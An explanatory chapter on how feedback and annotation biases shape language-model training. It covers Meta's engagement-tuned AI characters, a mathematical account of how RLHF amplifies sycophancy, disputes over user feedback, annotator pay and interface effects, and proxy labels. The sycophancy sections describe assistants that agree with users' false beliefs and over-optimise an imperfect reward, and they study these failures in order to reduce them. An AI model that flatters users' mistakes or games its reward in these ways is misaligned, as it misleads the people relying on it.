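Engineers at Meta reached a similar conclusion about thumbs ratings while developing AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters. Their target was engagement, which they measured by *breadth*, or how regularly users engage with the characters, and *depth*, or how much users engage when they do.

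The main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The team also trained models to predict what users would do after an answer, such as click thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two models' scores correlated highly with the main reward model's. But the team found the user-behaviour scores unsuitable for direct optimisation because of four biases.

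The first is delayed feedback. Users often give no thumbs up to an early clarifying question and click only when they receive a final, concrete answer. Models trained on thumbs therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Meta recorded the label as 1 if the user clicked thumbs up and 0 otherwise, so a satisfied user who didn't click counted the same as a dissatisfied one. Suppose clarifying questions please users 80 per cent of the time and immediate answers 60 per cent, but pleased users click thumbs up after only 1 per cent of questions and 5 per cent of answers. The questions then get a thumbs up 0.8 per cent of the time and the answers 3 per cent. A model trained on these labels would rate the immediate answers almost four times as likely to earn approval, although the questions please more people. The same kind of error occurs when medical records list untested patients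 as "negative".

Users also tend to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the assistant is probably saying "thank you" or "have a good night". They may be approving of the earlier answers, but the label is attached to the farewell, so the model learns to score pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues compare this to sycophancy in ChatGPT.

Another bias comes from the mix of tasks. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs considerably between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict many ratings correctly just by recognising the task. This doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same request, because the task is the same for both.

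Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. Someone delighted by the third answer may give a thumbs up to a mediocre fourth, and a model can learn to predict that rating from the user's cheerful messages without assessing the fourth answer.

The team had also seen what happens when optimisation goes too far. Before releasing a version, they calculated its *win rate*, the share of prompts for which the reward model scored its answer above the previous version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. Version 12 reached 70.7 per cent on prompts from users, but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from Meta's internal testing. The team then compared it with the current version in a week-long A/B test:

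| | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| Version 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| Version 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| Version 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 also used too many emojis. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to *overfitting*, meaning that training had pushed the assistant towards kinds of answer that the reward model scored unreliably. They do not blame the thumbs models in particular, so version 12 is evidence about the risk of optimising any imperfect reward.

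Afterwards, the team aimed to keep win rates below 65 per cent. They still used the models that predict thumbs up and continued conversation, but only to provide additional scores for ranking candidate answers. They then selected examples from these answers for the assistant to imitate. This optimises for the scores less strongly than repeatedly adjusting the assistant to raise them.

Some unwanted habits have sources other than the labels or the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so that emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the increase to language models imitating the style of earlier messages in a conversation, which already contained emojis.

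### How a slight preference for agreement grows

The experiences of OpenAI and Meta suggest that optimisation can exaggerate a bias in feedback, but neither shows exactly how. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for one kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief. For prompts that express such a belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

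If training fully maximises the reward minus the penalty for distance, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight of e^(β*r*), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree before training, *m*₁ the average weight of the agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average weight of the correcting ones. After training,

share of agreeing answers = *p* *m*₁ / (*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀)

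If some answers of each kind exist at the start, agreement becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. Shapira and colleagues express the same condition as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to rise together. With *A* equal to 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one,

change in agreement = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / average of e^(β*r*)

The covariance and the average are both computed over the starting assistant's answers. If agreeing answers tend to have larger weights, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement. When β is small, it is enough to check whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

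The researchers trace this reward gap back to the preference labels. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, can show which kind people prefer. The *mixed-pair bias statistic* is the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over these pairs, where *P* is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the statistic equals the gap in average reward. Collecting more labels of the same kind would therefore not remove the gap.

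Suppose that in every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, raters choose the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time. The reward gap between the two answers is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If, for simplicity, all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers share a lower one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β.

| Optimisation strength β | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 10% |
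|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

At β = 1, an assistant that initially agrees with 50 per cent of users' mistakes ends up agreeing as often as raters preferred agreement. At β = 10, it agrees 88 per cent of the time, although raters only slightly preferred agreement. An assistant that initially agrees with only 1 per cent of users' mistakes would reach about 7 per cent at β = 10. According to Shapira and colleagues, amplification almost disappears when the starting assistant is confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

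Real rewards vary within each kind of answer, and this can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually good one, has a reward of 3. The average correction scores only 0.3, so weak optimisation (β = 0.5) raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 55 per cent. Stronger optimisation (β = 2) instead lowers it from 50 to 15 per cent, because the excellent corrections get very large weights. A few extremely high-scoring agreeing answers could have the opposite effect.

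A preference for agreement in most comparisons does not guarantee a reward gap either. Suppose 90 per cent of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are so absurd that they each win only 1 per cent of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54 per cent of all mixed pairs, but the statistic is about −0.09 because the heavy defeats outweigh the narrow wins.

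### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using general-knowledge questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an unjustified challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The answers meant to support the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of different sizes.

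These reward models therefore scored the correction above the user's mistake on most prompts, but did the reverse on a substantial minority. The exact share is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. If the supportive answers were more confident or encouraging, that tone may explain some of the gap. The reward models were also small compared with many that companies use, so the figure may not apply to commercial assistants.

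The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They used *best-of-N* selection, in which an assistant writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing *N* strengthens the optimisation without further training. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts.

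Some connection was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the answers came from a different assistant with no instructions to agree or disagree, so the result shows that the gap was not limited to the artificial answers. A version of that assistant trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

The mathematics does not explain why people would prefer agreement. Raters may find agreement more supportive or polite even if they don't share the user's belief, and those who do share the user's mistake may think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users do when they click thumbs up or down, than when they rate answers to other people's prompts.

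### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty λ (lambda) from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a 55 per cent preference, the formula gives λ = 0.20, exactly the reward gap. Agreeing and correcting answers then have equal rewards, and the share of agreement stays at 50 per cent. The researchers prove that, among all the assistants that agree no more often than the starting one, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. In this sense it sacrifices as little as possible of what the assistant learns from feedback.

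The penalty only prevents agreement with users' mistakes from increasing. An assistant that agrees with half of these mistakes before training will still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. This holds the average level of agreement steady, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

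A more serious difficulty is that the developer must detect which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support it through what it emphasises. If the detector makes consistent mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing in ways the detector misses. The detector might also penalise agreement with users who are right, which would replace one bias with another.

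Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. It is still unclear whether the exact penalty preserves more of the assistant's other abilities than a cruder one.

### The dispute over the value of user feedback

Besides giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, users give feedback in their next message, for example by pointing out an error or asking for a missing label on a chart. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such messages in two large collections of conversations and concluded that they were a noisy learning signal. Praise was rare, and some of it was for harmful answers that users had tricked an assistant into giving.

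Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could help improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the conversations, to write new answers to prompts that had drawn a complaint. In one version they gave it the complaint as well as the original prompt, and in another only the prompt. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. An AI judge scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions and follow-ups, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the results for WildChat, one of the two collections.

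| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the harder WildBench requests, both models did better when the new answers were written without using the complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

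Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that automated judges miss the improvement. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, so they knew what a successful correction had to change. They then asked a larger and a smaller model to improve the damaged answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real feedback.

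| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even a message saying only that something was wrong, which is close to a thumbs down, raised the larger model's rate on inserted errors to 89.7 per cent.

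The researchers then had an AI judge compare the two revised answers without seeing the feedback. When only the answer written with real feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. The judge was particularly unreliable on problems that the larger model could not fix unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to miss the same errors as the model it is judging, and to favour improvements in style.

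This may explain one of Liu and colleagues' results. They used a reward model to compare new answers from one collection. The answers written with the complaint won only 19 per cent of the time when the reward model was not given the complaint, and 48 per cent when it was. The same explanation cannot yet be applied to the poor WildBench scores after training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers but did not train a model on them.

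In their tests with real feedback, a new answer counted as a success if a second AI judge rated it as having addressed the feedback, so agreeing with a mistaken user could count as a fix. The researchers removed feedback that reflected personal taste, but they acknowledge that addressing a complaint does not guarantee a correct answer. Agreement between a human annotator and the AI judge was 0.81 on the inserted errors but only 0.24 on the real conversations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence that feedback helps is therefore strongest where the user is known to be right.

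Reward models can learn a great deal from user feedback. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, trained one on about 17,000 likes and dislikes from a Chinese assistant. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, it predicted users' reactions correctly 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent for the best of 26 general-purpose models. It was also better at recognising bad experiences, which all 26 tended to miss. However, explicit dislikes appeared in only 65 of 40,000 sampled sessions, so it is unclear whether the users who respond are typical of the rest. Because the test treats users' reactions as the correct answers, it shows that feedback is predictable, but not that the answers people like are true or good for them.

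In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages by how satisfied the users seemed. In an initial sample, about 82 per cent of messages expressed no clear opinion, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. After filtering, 186,000 labelled answers remained. A reward model trained on them performed about as well overall as conventional ones trained on preference labels. It did worse on one widely used test, but better than all the models it was compared with on a test designed to detect reward models that favour length or style over accuracy. Peng and colleagues think it did better on the second test because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

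The same data contained a small but damaging systematic error. When an assistant correctly refused a dangerous request, users often complained, and the sorting procedure labelled the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3 per cent of the total. They also trained a reward model without this correction and compared the two on pairs of answers:

| | With 572 labels corrected | Without the correction |
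|---|---|---|
| Correctly favours refusing a dangerous request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Correctly favours answering a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model performed worse than chance on requests that should be refused. It did better on harmless requests because it had learned to score refusals low in general. The complaints alone did not show which refusals were justified, so Peng and colleagues added a second step in which the language model that had sorted the messages judged the refusals.

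## How pay, instructions and suggested answers shape hired annotators' labels

Developers collect labels from chat assistant users, who give feedback only when they choose to, and from hired annotators, who label the examples they are assigned. The annotators' employer decides how much time they have, how to word the question, what else appears on the screen and how to check the work. Each of these decisions can bias the labels.

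### Who does the work

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. The instructions call for answers that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", and the contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

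Annotators often work for outside companies, which may hire through further subcontractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 companies, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and earned a median wage of $15 an hour. The German development agency GIZ (2026) has studied similar work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

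Sixty-nine per cent of the American workers had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14 per cent thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 31 per cent had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. One Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the worker was paid for only five, so a wage of $14 an hour would fall to $7.

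More than 60 per cent sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time. This could cause sampling bias as well as wrong labels, if long or difficult examples are less likely to be labelled.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, so dissatisfied workers may be over-represented. The survey also did not compare labels made under pressure with labels made without it. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75 per cent of unusable work, but nobody measured how many labels were wrong, or in which direction.

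*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their jobs for secretly using AI in their work. Mercor, which supplies some of OpenAI's contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software because it is unreliable. These checks cannot show how many people go undetected.

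Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This may do less damage than it seems, because both weaken the recorded preference without favouring any particular style of answer. Suppose 70 per cent of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in ten chose at random, raters would still choose A 68 per cent of the time, and if one in ten picked the answer they thought was worse, the figure would be 66 per cent. If one in ten instead copied a chatbot that tended to choose long answers, the labels would be biased towards length.

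### Instructions, screen layout and order

Small changes in wording can change people's answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) cite a classic example from survey research in which people respond differently when asked if the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked if it should "allow" them. Similarly, in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, asking people about features led to more recorded violations than asking them to apply the rule.

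Employers sometimes change the instructions during a project. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began asking them to rate the parts they understood. A rater might now approve a clearly written medical answer without noticing that the dose is wrong, so ratings from before and after the change may not be comparable.

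Screen layout affects labels even when the instructions stay the same. Kern and colleagues asked 917 paid annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The researchers gave all the annotators the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three annotators labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

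| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

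The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators found less hate speech when the hate speech question came second. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, the share was 46.6 per cent when the question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came second.

Fatigue might explain part of this. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice labelled fewer of them offensive if they judged offensiveness on the second pass rather than the first, and models predicted those second-pass labels less well. Kern and colleagues suggest that these annotators were tired, but did not test this. The annotators had also already judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech, which may have changed what they counted as merely offensive.

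Working speed alone doesn't show whether annotators are being careless, because people also get faster with practice. In the data used by *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators became faster over roughly their first 25 tweets and showed possible signs of fatigue later. Employers can at least show each annotator the examples in a different order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

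The layout also affected what models learned. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout, then compared the resulting models' predictions for new tweets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between models ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. The experiment cannot show which layout gives the right answers, because the researchers had no independent standard for either category.

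### Suggested labels

To save time, an employer may show annotators a label suggested by an AI system and ask them to check it. Annotators can then err by leaving a wrong label unchanged (*undercorrection*) or changing a right one (*overcorrection*).

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had found the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. Human review of this kind would therefore leave many conceptual errors uncorrected.

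Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the other half. The extra effort of typing therefore moved the labels towards the supposed AI's answers but had little effect on overall accuracy. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate even though they rejected more correct suggestions.

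Suggestions can have a larger effect when the task requires interpretation. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from discussions about Covid in New York and chose from 20 themes. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
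|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the people's majority labels are the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover different ways of presenting the suggestions, and the F1 score penalises both missed and unnecessary labels. The score rose although GPT-4's labels had not changed, so a developer who tested the model against the assisted labels would greatly overestimate its agreement with unassisted people. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to be about. "Basing decisions on data" was labelled as a motive in 4 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them.

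GPT-4's suggestions may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked. However, Schroeder and colleagues warn that high agreement among the annotators is no longer evidence of this, because they had all seen the same suggestions. Annotators also took longer when they had suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

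Telling people that a suggestion comes from an AI can make them correct it less, but this may depend on whether the suggestion is too high or too low. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to mark one student exercise each. Teachers saw a checklist of which of the student's five answers were correct and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. The suggestion was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

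| Suggested mark | Average gap if attributed to a colleague | Average gap if attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. Teachers checking an AI's marks might therefore leave more unfairly low marks in place than if they were checking a colleague's. For lenient marks, the difference between the AI and the colleague was not statistically significant. Lenient marks left a larger gap than harsh ones, whoever had supposedly given them. The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, which it rarely is in real marking.

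*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore reject some good suggestions and still miss the AI's confident errors.

If an AI's errors are systematic, its human reviewers can reproduce them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified simple patterns of dark and light cells with help from a biased AI. They made errors on the type of pattern the AI got wrong and almost none on the others. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced this effect. In one experiment, 93 per cent of people who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of people who were not. Participants who accepted more of the biased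 advice also tended to find it more helpful, so annotators' satisfaction with suggested labels is poor evidence that the labels are right.

### Payment and agreement checks

An annotator paid a fixed amount per item earns more by working faster. Employers can offer a bonus for accuracy, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or the participants may already have been doing their best. The researchers also review earlier studies, which have conflicting results on whether performance pay helps.

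Rewarding accuracy is harder when nobody knows the right answers, so many checks compare annotators' answers with one another instead. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) notes that rewards for agreement can encourage answers that carry little information.

Suppose the home-repair platform hires people to judge repairs from photographs and pays each of them 10 cents whenever two annotators agree. Eighty per cent of the repairs are sound, and a careful annotator judges both sound and faulty repairs correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two careful annotators agree on

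0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of repairs.

Someone who answers "good" without looking agrees with a careful annotator on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent.

Looking at the photograph therefore earns an annotator less than one extra cent and takes much longer than guessing. If everyone else also answers "good" without looking, a guesser agrees with them every time, but a careful annotator agrees only 74 per cent of the time. The check then penalises the only annotator whose labels are informative, and the guessers label every faulty repair "good".

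Even an annotator who looks carefully has a reason to give the answer they expect from the majority. For example, an electrician who spots a loose connection, but expects seven in ten annotators to miss it, is more likely to be paid if she calls the repair "good". One business specialist told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down the specialist's work, and that managers would rather have more output than a proper appeal.

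*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a contract that pays more when an annotator's average agreement passes a threshold. It assumes that the chance of agreement is

(1 + *c*η) / 2

where η measures the annotator's care and *c* is a positive constant. Without any care, agreement is 50 per cent, as with a coin toss, so high agreement is a sign of effort. This is reasonable for someone who chooses between two answers at random. It would not apply to an annotator who always picked the longer answer, if most other people tended to prefer it too.

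Employers can mix in *golden questions*, whose answers they already know, instead of comparing annotators with one another. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that look like ordinary tasks and have highly certain answers. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than conventional attention checks, which tell the participant what to answer.

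Questions whose answers are certain tend to be easy, however, so they may catch guessers without revealing errors that careful people share. Choosing questions because earlier annotators agreed on them makes this worse. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, checked their annotators' understanding with questions on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed. About 12 per cent of answers to these checks were wrong, and the rate did not differ significantly between people who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't. This suggests that people who saw them still read the excerpts, but it doesn't show that their harder judgements were right.

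### Stress that affects many raters

Chew and colleagues attribute part of the error in a label to the rater's temporary condition, such as a headache. One rater's headache has little to do with another's, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and postpone practical advice.

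Let *p*₀ be the share of raters who would prefer a validating answer under normal conditions, *f* the share of labels made under stress, and δ (delta) the average change that stress causes. The share recorded in the data is then

*p*₀ + *f* × δ

If stress makes some raters favour validation and others dislike it, the average shift, δ, is close to zero and the effects cancel over many labels. But if a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, a preference of 50 per cent becomes 53 per cent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the extra 3 points, even if the raters' choices are otherwise independent.

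When raters share an employer, a schedule and upsetting material, their labels may also vary together, for instance because they all have a bad week. As with customers who follow earlier ratings, this correlation makes the average label less precise but doesn't change how far their labels are shifted on average. Nobody has measured how strong the correlation is among such raters.

An agreement check compares stressed raters only with one another, so it would miss a shift they all share. If stress raised every rater's chance of choosing the validating answer from 50 to 65 per cent, agreement between two raters would rise from 50 to 54.5 per cent, and the labels would look slightly more reliable. Optimisation could then enlarge the shift. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a 53 per cent preference for validating answers could raise their share from 50 to 77 per cent at β = 10.

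Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests of this hypothesis but report no measured effect. Most of the evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 62 per cent of workers said their employer offered no mental health support, but this doesn't show that their preferences changed.

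The most direct of the five predictions is that raters' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. Other predictions concern finished models, such as that they are more validating when a user is distressed or lonely than when the user asks a neutral question. This would be weaker evidence, because a company might have designed its assistant to behave that way. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral tasks, then have both groups compare the same answers.

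### When a language model supplies the labels

An employer can also replace the annotators with a language model, which doesn't get tired and usually gives the same label when it labels the same item again. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested seven models on the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment. They used 12 versions of the task, which varied in whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each version.

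When the model and the task stayed the same, the median agreement between runs was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.76 when the same model received a different version of the task. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54.

The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 per cent, depending on the model and the version of the task. On average, GPT-5.4 applied the label to 18.6 per cent of tweets and GPT-4o-mini to 39.8 per cent. In a large group of human annotators, the strict and the lenient partly offset one another, but when one model does all the labelling, its strictness affects every label.

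More data would not reveal this. For offensive language, the usual margin of error for 3,000 tweets is ±1.5 percentage points. When Reiter and colleagues included the variation between models and versions of the task, the margin was ±12.8 points for offensive language and ±17.7 points for hate speech.

People are also sensitive to task design, but less so in this comparison. Among the versions that didn't ask for confidence, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for the models and 3.3 points across the five human layouts. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is approximate because the models' versions and the human layouts were not identical. Testing a task on people is also a poor guide to how a model will respond, since asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 points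 but raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

A model's stated confidence is of limited help in finding its errors. On average, it differed by 5 to 10 percentage points from how often the model's labels matched its own other labels, but by 11 to 16 points from how often they matched the human majority. Asking for confidence also raised the share of items marked offensive by 2.3 points.

Adding a second model may not cancel the first one's bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than with unassisted people (0.47 and 0.44, respectively). An employer who treated agreement between the two models as proof of accuracy could accept labels that reflect a bias they share.

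Reiter and colleagues did not train new models on the labels, so they don't show how much of the variation a trained model would reproduce. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech partly because their values differ, so labels for factual questions may vary less.

A model's consistent bias does less harm if the labels are used only to compare groups and the model is equally strict with each. But the home-repair platform might use a model that treats vague written complaints about wiring as more serious than vague complaints about taps. The labels would then show a false gap between electricians and plumbers, and running the model again would reproduce it almost exactly.

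## Proxy labels: health spending, arrests and oxygen readings

Hired annotators try to judge what the builders want to know, but many training sets contain no such judgements. Instead, the builders take something that an organisation already records for another purpose, such as a hospital's bills or a police force's arrests, and use it as a *proxy label* for a target quantity that nobody observed. These records cost very little to use and often cover many people over several years.

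The argument for using a proxy label has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation already records the proxy for nearly every case.
2. The proxy correlates with the target quantity.
3. The link between proxy and target is the same for everyone the model will compare.
4. Therefore, a model that predicts the proxy well will also rank people well on the target quantity.

Model builders often leave the third premise unstated, and it fails when the link differs between groups. Suppose the home-repair platform replaces star ratings with a label that marks a job "not good" if the customer books a free return visit for the same fault. Customers never do this after a sound repair. Homeowners do it after 80 per cent of faulty repairs, but tenants, who have to go through a landlord, do it after only 40 per cent. One plumber works for homeowners and does 20 per cent of jobs badly, while another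 works for tenants and does 30 per cent badly. Return visits follow 16 per cent of the first plumber's jobs but only 12 per cent of the second's. A model that predicted return visits perfectly would therefore rank the worse plumber higher, even though return visits correlate with faulty work in both groups.

### Health spending for health need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm. Industry estimates at the time put the number of people scored by such tools at about 200 million a year in the United States.

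The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctor to consider enrolling them if it was above the 55th. The algorithm did not receive the patient's race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

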